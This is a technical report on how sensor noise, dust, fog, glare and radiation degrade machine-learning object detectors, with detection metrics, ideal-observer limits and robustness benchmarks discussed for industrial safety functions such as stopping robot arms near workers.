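# Machine-learning object recognition under sensor noise and clutter, and its limits in safety-critical use

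## Object detectors, noise and safety functions: the basics

Machine object recognition means automatically finding and naming things in sensor data, such as people, vehicles and obstacles in a camera image. Most current systems use an object detector, a trained neural network that outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it detects. Factories, mines, construction sites and nuclear plants increasingly rely on these networks to keep machines away from people. In a typical case, a ceiling camera in a production hall monitors the area around a robot arm. Dust rises between the camera and the arm, and a worker steps within reach. The network has to find the worker in a low-contrast image early enough for the arm to stop before hitting them.

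In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a laboratory version of such a cell at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. Three ceiling cameras watch the arm, which must stop for people but keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people labelled in the test images, or about one in four. The team deliberately included hard cases, such as people behind objects or fully covered, so the figure is not a miss rate for an ordinary shift.

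Degraded images and crowded scenes make today's detectors miss more objects, and often nothing in the output shows the error. Better training, image restoration and additional sensors each recover some of the missed detections, although one dust cloud can disable several sensors at once. A learned detector can add protection to a machine that is already safe by other means, but the case for relying on it alone to stop the machine is much weaker.

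### From image to boxes

*Tracking Feral Horses in Aerial Video Using Oriented Bounding Boxes* (2026) describes how YOLO11, a detector in the widely used YOLO family, finds objects. The network first converts the image into feature maps at three scales. These maps are grids of numbers that record where certain visual patterns occur. For each position in the grids, the network predicts the distances to the four sides of a possible box and a probability for each class. The software then discards every box whose confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, falls below a fixed threshold. Finally, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several overlap heavily.

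The network thus generates far more candidates than there are objects. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, YOLO26, in which one output branch produces 8,400 candidates per image and still needs duplicate removal. The default branch learns to give a single box per object and returns at most 300 detections. After thresholding, the rest of the machine receives only a short list of boxes. An empty list can mean that the floor is empty or that the network missed a worker, and nothing in the list distinguishes the two cases.

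### Recall, precision, box overlap and mAP

Suppose an image shows ten people and the detector draws eleven boxes, eight on people and three on other things, such as a coat on a hook. The detector has missed two people (false negatives) and raised three false alarms (false positives). Recall is the share of the people present that it found, 8/10 or 0.80. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, 8/11 or 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is of little use here. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026), a study of solar images, points out that nobody labels the regions that contain nothing, so there is no clear count of correct rejections.

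A detector's box can match a person's position more or less closely, so evaluators compare it with a box that a human annotator drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives the intersection over union, or IoU. If the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels further right, they share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With the common threshold of 0.5, the person counts as found. With a threshold of 0.75, the same box counts as a false alarm and the person as a miss, although 20 pixels would hardly matter to a robot arm that only needs to stop.

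Recall and precision also change with the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) sums up performance over all thresholds. The evaluator sorts the boxes by score, works down the list, and computes

AP = Σ (r_k − r_{k−1}) · p_k

where r_k and p_k are the recall and precision at the k-th threshold; this is the form in *Label-free cell counting and viability prediction with brightfield imaging and deep learning* (2026). Suppose that in the example the six highest-scoring boxes are right, the seventh wrong, the eighth right, the ninth and tenth wrong and the eleventh right. Each person found adds 0.1 to recall. Precision is 1 for the first six people, 7/8 for the next and 8/11 for the last, so AP is 0.1 × (6 + 0.875 + 0.727), or 0.76. The two people without a box add nothing.

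Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. If the same detector reached 0.90 on vehicles, its mAP would be 0.83, which would hide the weaker result on people. mAP@50 uses an IoU limit of 0.5, while mAP@50-95 averages over ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95. On COCO, the image collection most developers use to compare detectors, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100. The largest model in *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) was the first real-time detector to pass 60. mAP combines missed objects, false alarms, poor box placement and badly ordered confidence scores into one number, so a score of 57.5 does not mean that a detector finds 57.5 percent of the objects.

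A machine in operation runs at one threshold, and its results there can be quite different. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two publicly available detectors on 4,306 test images and raised an alarm whenever any fire or smoke box's confidence score reached the threshold.

| Detector | mAP@50 | Threshold | Fire and smoke images missed | False alarms on other images |
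|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.746 | 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.746 | 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.771 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.771 | 0.5 | 8.4% | 0.9% |

The two detectors have nearly the same mAP, yet at a threshold of 0.5 one misses twice as many fires as the other. Halving the threshold removes about three quarters of the misses and roughly triples the false alarms. When Sandireddy set the threshold to miss only 1 percent, false alarms rose to between 6.7 and 21.9 percent, depending on the detector and on the rule for combining boxes. The same trade-off will apply to a person detector in a factory, but the percentages will not, because the study covers one collection of fire photographs.

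Lowering the confidence threshold recovers a missed object only if the network has produced a box for it. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) gives examples of small objects with correct boxes but scores of 0.08 to 0.11, which a threshold of 0.3 discards. A lower threshold would keep them, but it would also let in many false boxes. In the worst misses that Sandireddy examined, there was no box even at a threshold of 0.001. Kurzidem and colleagues advise developers to look at absolute numbers of misses and false alarms, because a detector with a high mAP can still make systematic errors.

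### Noise, clutter and the conditions of use

Noise is random or unwanted variation in the sensor signal that does not come from the object of interest, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Clutter is other objects, surfaces or echoes that hide the object or resemble it, such as a stack of pallets in front of a worker or overalls on a hook. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Averaging several exposures reduces random noise but does not remove the pallets, because they appear in every exposure.

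Noise is one form of degradation, which covers any loss of signal quality. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sort degradations by origin and by appearance. A degradation can arise in the environment (fog, rain or dust), the sensor and its optics, the processing that turns the raw signal into an image, or the transfer of that image to the computer. They list eleven kinds of visible effect, including noise and blur. Appearance alone can mislead because different causes, such as an out-of-focus lens and a fast-moving target, can both blur the image. A detector that copes with a benchmark's artificial blur may still fail on real motion blur.

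Benchmarks usually apply artificial degradations at severity levels from 1 to 5, but these levels have no common unit. Becker and colleagues compared two implementations of the same named blur and found that their levels did not match, so "severity 3" in one test may be much milder than in another.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. Degraded images cause it, but so can sharp ones, such as images of workers in full protective suits when the training images showed people in ordinary clothes. Robinson and colleagues found that developers have tuned recent detectors so closely to COCO that some, including YOLOv8, do poorly on datasets with a different make-up. A high COCO score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work well in a dusty production hall.

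Engineers write down the conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For the robot cell, Kurzidem and colleagues included airborne particles, light levels and temperature, the layout and shadows of the hall, and people who walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. The domain matters more than it would for ordinary software because nobody can specify exactly what a person looks like in pixels. Instead, the training data, which developers collect to cover the domain, take the place of a specification. If the domain includes only light dust, the tests support no claim about a dense cloud, although the detector will still produce lists of boxes in one.

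Deliberate attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses but are a different problem. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, use separate methods to analyse safety and security in self-driving cars. They rate safety risks by the severity of the harm, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could still intervene, and security risks by the impact and feasibility of an attack. One of their cases is a sticker on a vehicle that causes the network to report an empty road. Engineers can estimate how often dust of a given density occurs and test on samples of it, but good results in those tests are poor evidence of security because an attacker looks for inputs that the tests left out.

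### Safety functions and safe states

A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. According to *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the research institute of the German accident insurers, the definition of a safety function must include a triggering event, a reaction and a dangerous machine part. In the guide's lathe example, opening the front door brings one axis to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds. In the robot cell, the triggering event is a person coming within reach, the reaction is a stop, and the dangerous part is the arm.

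The lathe registers the event with a position switch on the door, whereas the robot cell relies on a network to infer it from pixels. If the network misses the event, the safety function never starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery defines a safety function similarly and includes software among safety components, so a detector sold to fulfil a safety function can legally be a safety component.

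The reaction brings the machine into a safe state, a condition meant to prevent harm. For most machines this is standstill with the drive power off, which has the advantage that a power failure usually leads to the same result. Apfeld and colleagues add that the machine should generally stay in that state until the triggering event is over. This is harder to ensure with a camera than with a door switch, because if the detector loses a worker who is crouching behind the stopped arm, the control software may treat the area as clear. Conventional machines may need a manual reset where someone can step behind the safety door, and the same reasoning applies to camera-based detection.

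Some machines become unsafe when their power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-legged robot that falls over without power. Its safe state is balanced standing, which requires its control software to keep working.

### Warning a driver and stopping a machine

A camera system on an excavator might draw a box around anyone behind the vehicle and sound a buzzer. The system is advisory, because the driver decides whether to stop. If the detector misses someone, the driver still has mirrors and a direct view, so the risk is roughly what it would have been without the system, or somewhat higher if the driver has come to rely on the buzzer. If a factory removes the fence around a robot arm and relies on a detector alone to stop the arm, a miss leaves the worker with no other protection. Standards therefore limit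 how often safety functions like this one may fail dangerously.

The machinery standard ISO 12100 reflects this difference in its order of risk reduction. Designers must first remove the hazard by design where they can, then add guards and protective devices. They may use user information and organisational measures only for the risk that remains. A warning that leaves the decision to a person is closest to that last step and does not justify removing a guard.

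Similar technology can serve in either role, depending on what the designers rely on for safety. Ding and colleagues gave their humanoid a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, which stops the robot in front of obstacles. They left this stop out of their safety argument because they had not established how reliable or independent it was. They rely instead on a certified light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when someone interrupts it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a learned monitor with a more active role in a working factory. Its network uses three-dimensional sensor data to estimate how much of each zone around a robot is occupied. The robot stops if occupancy exceeds 0.1 percent in the inner zone, and slows to 70 percent of normal speed if it exceeds 0.1 percent only in the outer zone. The monitor intervened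 repeatedly as workers came to load parts, but its developers present it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

In a stopping function, a miss can be fatal, while a false alarm usually just interrupts production. This favours a low detection threshold, but only up to a point. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Industrial Sensors*, fences and light barriers protect workers but reduce efficiency, and AI-based detection is attractive because it could restore that efficiency without delays from false alarms. On video, even a small error rate per image can produce frequent false alarms. At ten images per second, a false alarm rate of 2.4 percent per image would mean a false alarm about every four seconds if the errors were evenly spread. In practice they would cluster, because consecutive images look alike.

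False alarms can also reduce safety by giving staff a reason to switch the detector off. Pilz's *Functional safety*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, warns that people have more incentive to tamper with safety devices when designers neglect productivity. Even one needless stop carries some risk for the walking humanoid, since the command may arrive mid-step, when the robot is standing on one leg.

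## How dust, fog, darkness and radiation degrade a sensor's signal

Becker and colleagues sort image degradations by the four stages that produce an image. Light travels from an object, such as a worker, through the air, a lens focuses it on a sensor, software turns the raw readings into a picture, and a cable or radio link carries the picture to the computer that runs the detector. Combining these stages with the visible effects gives twelve groups, such as sensor noise, weather, compression and transfer faults. The order of the stages matters because later processing can rearrange or discard what the sensor recorded about the scene, but cannot add to it.

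The remedy also depends on the stage at which the signal degrades. For example, blur from a badly focused lens varies with the object's distance and the lens aperture, while motion blur depends on how far the object moves while the shutter is open. Noise-reduction software can also blur an image, often by the same amount everywhere. A shorter exposure reduces only the motion blur, and it makes a dark image noisier.

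Classifying image degradations by their source is partly a matter of convention. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for networks that estimate distance from a single image, lists noise under data processing, whereas Becker and colleagues assign most of it to the sensor. The physics of light supports assigning it to the sensor, at least for the noise that appears in the dark.

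### Darkness and photon noise

A camera pixel in effect counts photons, and photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average will vary by about √N from one exposure to the next. The electronics add their own variation when they read the pixel out, called read noise (r). The two sources are independent, so their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

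With a read noise of 5, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has an SNR of about 100. In a dark corner where the same pixel collects 25 photons, the SNR is about 3.5. Even a camera with no read noise would reach only 5, because photon noise is a quantum effect that no camera can avoid (Treibitz and Schechner, 2012, *Resolution loss without imaging blur*). Turning up the gain brightens the picture but multiplies the noise along with the signal.

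A longer exposure collects more light but increases motion blur. Going from 10 to 40 milliseconds would raise the photon count from 25 to 100 and the SNR to about 9, but a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second would move 6.4 centimetres during the exposure instead of 1.6.

Noise hides small objects before large ones. When Treibitz and Schechner added noise to a photograph of a tree, the small branches vanished while the trunk remained visible. Averaging neighbouring pixels suppresses random noise, but only works if the object covers enough pixels. In the dark, a camera may therefore still show a person standing in an aisle but not a hand reaching into a press.

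### Fog and dust in front of a camera

Fog droplets and dust particles scatter some of the object's light out of its path to the camera, and they scatter light from elsewhere into that path. The standard formula for the result is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of fog too thick to see through. The transmittance t, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, depends on the distance d and on β, the rate at which the air removes light. With β = 0.06 per metre, 30 percent of the light reaches the camera from an object 20 metres away, and 5 percent from one 50 metres away.

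Suppose that in clear air a worker's jacket gives 10,000 photons per pixel and the wall behind it 6,000, and that a pixel seeing only fog would also receive 10,000. In clear air, the difference of 4,000 photons between jacket and wall is about 45 times the noise. At 50 metres in the fog, the difference shrinks to 200 photons. The noise is still about 100 photons, because light scattered by the fog replaces the light lost from the jacket and wall, and its photons arrive just as randomly. The jacket now differs from the wall by only twice the noise.

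Software can stretch the contrast by subtracting the fog's average brightness and dividing the rest by t, which here multiplies it by 20. That restores the difference to 4,000 photons but also raises the noise from 100 to 2,000, so the ratio is still 2. *Multi-Scale Single Image Dehazing Using Laplacian and Gaussian Pyramids* (2021) shows the same effect in its equations, where the restored image contains the original noise divided by t. Dehazing programs commonly set a minimum divisor, such as 0.1, which in this example would limit the amplification to a factor of 10 and leave about half of the lost contrast unrestored. Stretching does not improve the measurement, but it can still help a network that performs poorly on pale images.

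Averaging successive frames improves the measurement slowly, because noise falls with the square root of the number of frames while contrast falls exponentially with distance. Averaging four frames halves the noise, which at β = 0.06 compensates for about 12 more metres of fog if nothing in the scene moves. *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media* (2024), which compared simulations with measurements in a fog chamber and outdoors, reports that averaging extended the imaging range by a factor of 1.2.

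Treibitz and Schechner illustrate the combined effect of haze and object size with photographs of a city in mist. At 2 kilometres the outlines of buildings were visible but their windows were not, and at 3.5 kilometres even the outlines were lost in the noise despite contrast stretching. Industrial dust reduces contrast over much shorter distances. A cloud 3 metres thick with β = 1 per metre also lets through 5 percent of the light, so a worker standing just behind it, a few metres from the camera, has as little contrast as one 50 metres away in the thinner fog.

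Real clouds are also uneven. In *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022), Narayanan, Hu and colleagues covered a test field with fog oil from military smoke generators and used lasers to measure the transmittance, which fell from 100 percent to below 1 percent. They caution that two laser instruments give only local readings when the smoke is patchy. A single value of β for a whole production hall is therefore a rough summary, and a worker can step from a clear patch into a dense one within a second.

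### Lidar echoes and radar ghosts

A lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses, so darkness does not affect it, but the light must cross the dust twice. If β is again 0.06 per metre at the laser's wavelength, dust reduces the echo from an object 20 metres away to 9 percent of its clear-air strength, and the echo from one 50 metres away to 0.25 percent.

The dust also produces echoes. Goodin, Durst and colleagues measured two types of lidar in *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust* (2013) and found that the probability of an echo from dust closely follows the dust's optical depth, which is β multiplied by the length of the path through the cloud. Dust close to the sensor causes the most trouble. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) tested two automotive lidars with dust clouds of controlled density and found that the light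 scattered back from the dust grew weaker as the cloud moved further away.

These false echoes can look like solid objects. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes tests in mines and tunnels where dust formed what looked like a wall in a vehicle's lidar data. The vehicle kept trying to avoid the apparent wall, which stayed a constant distance ahead of it.

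Operators can reduce the effect of dust by choosing which echo the lidar keeps. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) reports field tests with sensors for a large autonomous dump truck. When the lidar kept only the strongest echo of each pulse, a dense cloud nearby dominated the data. When it kept the last echo, the ground and objects behind the cloud reappeared. This works only if some of the pulse gets through the cloud. If the cloud blocks it completely, the lidar may receive only the dust's echo or none at all, and a missing echo looks the same as open space.

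Otsuki and colleagues also filtered out weak echoes, since dust usually reflects little light. In their test, traffic cones and a mannequin behind the dust returned strong echoes, but the ground behind it returned echoes as weak as the dust's. Their software therefore marks the weak points, identifies which points belong to the ground, and then deletes the marked points that are not ground. They set a separate intensity threshold for each lidar because intensity scales differ between models. The filter reduces false alarms, but it would also delete a person whose echo was as weak as the dust's. The test used only one mannequin, and its echoes were strong, so it gives little evidence that the filter would keep people in dark or dust-covered clothing.

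Radar uses radio waves, which are much longer than light waves and pass through most dust with little loss. Visage Technologies' *Why Dust Is one of the Most Complex Problems in Off-Highway Autonomy*, an article by a perception-software vendor, describes wet dirt on the sensor cover as a greater concern than airborne dust, because water absorbs the signal. It also mentions ghost targets and multipath in mine-like surroundings. In multipath, an echo reaches the radar by more than one route. If a person stands 10 metres away and part of the echo travels 14 metres back via a steel wall, the radar halves the total path of 24 metres and reports a second object, a ghost, at 12 metres in the direction of the wall. Metal machinery and tunnel walls create many such routes. A ghost causes a false alarm, and the strong echo from the wall itself can mask the much weaker echo from a person beside it.

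Every type of sensor is vulnerable to at least one kind of particle. The smoke generators that Narayanan and colleagues used can spread fog oil to block visible light, graphite to block infrared and carbon fibre to block radar. Engineers who combine sensors therefore need to know the type of particle in the air as well as its concentration.

### Glare, dirty lenses and hot surfaces

Treibitz and Schechner apply the haze formula to several problems at the lens. Light from a lamp just outside the picture scatters inside the optics and adds brightness, as fog does. A dirty window blocks and scatters light by different amounts at different points of the image. If software can estimate the added brightness, it can subtract it, but the photon noise from the added light remains.

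Strong glare does more harm than noise because it erases differences in brightness. Each pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge, and anything beyond that limit is recorded as the maximum value, usually 255 in an 8-bit image. If sun through a hall door pushes both a worker's jacket and the floor behind it past the limit, both are recorded as 255, and no contrast adjustment can separate them. A shorter exposure would have kept them distinct, but with more noise in the shadows. Mud on the lens, which Otsuki and colleagues list among the routine hazards of construction sites, can also erase part of the image until someone removes it.

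A thermal camera forms its image from the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, so it works without lighting. It needs a temperature difference to distinguish an object from its background. A person whose clothing is at 30 °C stands out against a wall at 20 °C but blends into a machine housing at 30 °C. Much hotter surfaces in the scene can also reduce contrast. If the camera spreads 256 grey levels evenly over a range of 500 °C, each level covers about 2 °C, and the person differs from the wall by only five levels. Polished metal adds clutter because it reflects infrared radiation, so the image can show a furnace or a person where there is none.

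### Speckle from ionising radiation

In a nuclear plant, gamma rays pass through the camera housing and release electric charge in the sensor. This charge is indistinguishable from charge released by light, so it produces a bright spot in the picture. In simulations reported in *Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones* (2025), the number of spots grew in proportion to the strength of the source. The spots change from frame to frame and are easiest to see in dark parts of the picture.

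Radiation degrades the image more in some cameras than in others. In *Strong Radiation Field Online Detection and Monitoring System with Camera*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) exposed two models to similar dose rates of about 80 grays per hour. The spots spoiled the image much more in one of them, an ordinary surveillance camera that adjusted its exposure and gain automatically. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate of 530 grays per hour inside Unit 2 of the damaged Fukushima plant. People cannot work in such radiation fields, so the objects to recognise are mostly obstacles in the path of a remote-controlled robot.

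In *Nuclear Radiation Degradation Study on HD Camera Based on CMOS Image Sensor*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) ran five identical industrial cameras for eight hours, each at a different dose rate from 1 to 100 grays per hour. At 10 grays per hour, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by less than 5 decibels, so it kept more than half of its value. At 20 and above, it fell far more. The camera at 100 grays per hour gave no picture beyond eight hours. Because the cameras at higher dose rates also accumulated higher total doses, the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of dose rate and total dose.

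Speckle from the momentary dose rate stops when the robot leaves the area, and software can remove much of it by comparing successive frames. Accumulated dose, however, damages the sensor itself. *Video Monitoring Application of CMOS 4T-PPD-APS Under γ-ray Radiation* describes how individual pixels develop a high dark current, which is charge that flows without light. These pixels stay bright in every frame, so averaging over time does not remove them.

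### Faults in processing and transmission

The camera's software corrects colours and brightness, replaces the readings of defective pixels, smooths noise and usually compresses the image. Each step can fail or discard something useful. Smoothing that makes a dark image look clean may erase a distant person, and compression saves space partly by rounding away faint differences in brightness. Many detectors also shrink the image before analysing it. If an image 1,920 pixels wide is shrunk to 640, a person 30 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide.

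Becker and colleagues measured how much simulated camera faults change an image. Across five severity levels, a white-balance fault produces a typical pixel error of roughly 3 to 4 percent of the full brightness range, while the error from a fault in the image cable harness rises from about 2 percent to about 23 percent. These figures do not predict how many objects a detector will miss, but they show that a loose connector can take a camera's image from nearly normal to badly corrupted.

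Some transmission faults drop frames, repeat them or give them the wrong time stamp, while each image still looks perfect. If the link repeats a sharp image of an empty floor for half a second, a worker can walk 80 centimetres into the danger zone while every measure of image quality stays normal. Becker and colleagues classify these faults separately because no single image shows them.

### The limit for any observer

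Some degraded images defeat every detector, however good its training. To see where that point lies, suppose a detector boils the sensor data down to one number that tends to be higher when a person is present. Noise makes the number vary around one average when the floor is empty and around a higher average when someone is there. The separability of the two cases is

d′ = (average with person − average without person) / noise

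where the noise is the standard deviation, assumed equal in both cases and normally distributed. The detector reports a person whenever the number exceeds a threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold must lie 4.26 standard deviations above the empty-floor average. At ten images per second and one independent decision per image, that would still mean a false stop about every three hours.

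With a person present, the average is d′ standard deviations above the empty-floor average, so the miss rate is Φ(4.26 − d′), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The miss rate is about 4 percent for d′ = 6 and about 90 percent for d′ = 3.

The limit applies to every detector because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics. According to the lemma, no method with a given false-alarm rate misses less often than one that compares how probable the data are with and without the object. A detector that makes this comparison perfectly is called the ideal observer. If the ideal observer misses 90 percent of people in a certain kind of image, a larger network will not do better on the same data at the same false-alarm rate.

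The foggy hall shows how suddenly the limit can arrive. An ideal observer can add up the evidence from all the pixels that cover the worker, which multiplies the contrast-to-noise ratio of one pixel by the square root of their number. Suppose the worker covers 1,200 pixels at 50 metres, and correspondingly fewer further away. With the same jacket, wall and fog as before, the values are:

| Distance | Light that arrives | Contrast-to-noise ratio per pixel | Pixels on worker | d′ | Misses |
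|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 5% | 2.0 | 1,200 | 69 | almost none |
| 82 m | 0.7% | 0.29 | 446 | 6.2 | 3% |
| 92 m | 0.4% | 0.16 | 354 | 3.0 | about 90% |

The ideal observer goes from almost always finding a worker to almost always missing one when the worker is ten metres farther away. In practice, detection will fail closer to the camera, because the ideal observer is given the worker's exact outline, position and brightness in advance and assumes perfectly even fog. Drifting dust has light and dark patches, which would hide a brightness difference as faint as the one at 82 metres.

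At the most severe levels of degradation, the sensor data contain no information about whether a person is present. *Information-driven design of imaging systems* (2024) expresses this information in bits. An image carries one bit if it is enough to tell which of two equally likely scenes is present. If it carries zero bits, even the best possible classifier does no better than guessing, which is right half the time.

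### Lost information and unused information

At 50 metres in the example, the ideal observer can easily detect the worker, although the image looks almost uniformly white. If a network misses the worker there, it has failed to use information that was in the image, and better training or a different network could help. If the camera has saturated or the worker is 100 metres away in the same fog, the information is lost, and only a different measurement can help: more light, a cleaner lens, a shorter distance or another sensor.

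Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, measured how close a network can come to the ideal observer's sensitivity. They simulated a camera that collects about 300 photons per pixel and trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, to tell whether a known pattern was present in the noise. For each pattern, they found the lowest contrast at which the network reached d′ = 1.5 and compared it with the contrast the ideal observer needed. The network's sensitivity was about 6 percent below the ideal observer's for faces, but only about a third of it for certain irregular textures.

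Reith and Wandell also took a simple striped pattern that the network detected almost perfectly and shuffled its pixels into a fixed random order. The shuffled pattern contains as much information as the original, and the ideal observer detects it equally well. But the network's sensitivity fell to 70 percent below the ideal, and a much simpler linear classifier did better. They attribute the weakness to the network's design, which relies on small filters that detect the same local patterns across the image, because shuffling removes those patterns.

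People and vehicles resemble the faces more than the shuffled stripes, which is encouraging, but the network reached its near-ideal results under favourable conditions. It had to recognise only one known pattern, it trained separately at every contrast level, and it needed at least 100,000 noisy examples to approach the limit. A person detector trained mostly on clear daylight photographs lacks this training, so it may miss people in images where the ideal observer would find nearly all of them.

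## How much accuracy recognition networks lose under noise, and why

An ideal observer could still find the worker 50 metres away in the foggy hall. Researchers usually test how often real networks fail on such images by artificially degrading labelled photographs and counting the additional errors. Both versions show the same scene, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the degradation.

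### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Most of these tests follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from ImageNet, a large photo collection for image classification, the simpler task of naming the main object in a picture without locating it. To its validation images they applied 15 artificial degradations, which they call corruptions, at five severity levels each:

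- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training networks on the corruptions in their benchmark, because it is meant to measure how well a network performs on degradation that was not in its training data.

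Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s,c) is the share of images that a network misclassifies under corruption c at severity level s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better. A second measure first subtracts each network's errors on clean images:

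Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

A network can do much better than AlexNet on corruption error but barely better on relative corruption error. On clean images, AlexNet misclassifies 43.5 percent and ResNet-50, a newer network, 23.9 percent. Suppose that in fog, averaged over the five levels, these figures rise to 80 and 60 percent. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 60/80, or 75 percent. Its relative corruption error, the ratio of the increases in error, is 36.1/36.5, or 99 percent, because it loses almost as much accuracy in fog as AlexNet does.

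ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, with errors for individual corruptions ranging from 57 for brightness changes to 89 for frosted glass. Relative mCE had hardly changed since AlexNet and, if anything, was slightly worse. Networks had improved on degraded images only because they had become better at recognising objects in general.

### From classification to detection

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three detection datasets. They average a detector's precision score P over all corruptions and levels, which gives the mean performance under corruption, and divide the result by the score on clean images:

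mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σₛ P(s,c)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

On degraded images, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, kept 60 percent of its clean score on Pascal VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs, 50 percent on COCO, and only 33 percent on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the Pascal score accepts any box with an IoU above 0.5, while the other two also reward precise placement. Some of the losses occurred on images where a person could still see the objects clearly.

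### Losses in current detectors

Newer detectors score higher on clean images, and their accuracy losses vary widely. Becker and colleagues built a broader benchmark, COCO-Degradation, with 59 types of image degradation: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 that imitate faults in real cameras. They applied each type at five levels to 5,000 COCO images and tested YOLOv10-m, a medium-sized detector from 2024.

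At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C degradations generally reduced mAP more than the image-quality ones. ImageNet-C was designed to stress networks, whereas image-quality researchers also need distortions that people can only just notice. The camera faults behaved differently from both and included abrupt failures. One of them disables the step that replaces the readings of defective pixels. A radiation-damaged camera with many bright pixels depends heavily on this step. The typical pixel error from this fault rises from about 7 percent of the full brightness range at the first severity level to about 35 percent at the last.

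*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 variants of six open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever objects a user names in text. It tested them on images degraded by pixelation (shrinking an image and enlarging it again), the shimmering distortion of hot air, and motion blur. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on the COCO dataset for four of the variants. The backbone is the part of the network that turns the image into feature maps.

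| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Pixelation | Hot air | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-X | YOLOv8 (convolutional) | 46.7 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 29.5 |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 53.7 | 26.9 | 14.4 | 31.2 |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L (transformer) | 60.3 | 42.2 | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 (transformer) | 61.7 | 51.8 | 31.5 | 45.3 |

YOLO-World-X scores about three quarters as high as GLEE-Pro on clean images, but less than a fifth as high on pixelated ones. The gap is much smaller under motion blur, where YOLO-World-X keeps 63 percent of its clean score and GLEE-Pro keeps 73 percent. Hot air halves the score of even the best detector in the table. A foundry and a site with fast-moving vehicles could therefore reasonably choose different detectors, and the clean score would be a poor guide for either.

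### Infrared detectors

Large infrared datasets are scarce, so developers of thermal-image detectors usually retrain a detector built for colour photographs on a smaller infrared set. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, tested how this affects robustness by applying 14 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, to infrared surveillance images of pedestrians. The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN at an IoU of 0.5.

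| Images | Trained on colour photographs only | Retrained on infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.2 | 93.7 |
| Pixelation | 4.0 | 87.7 |
| Motion blur | 26.4 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.2 | 67.5 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| Brightness | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 |
| Contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 |
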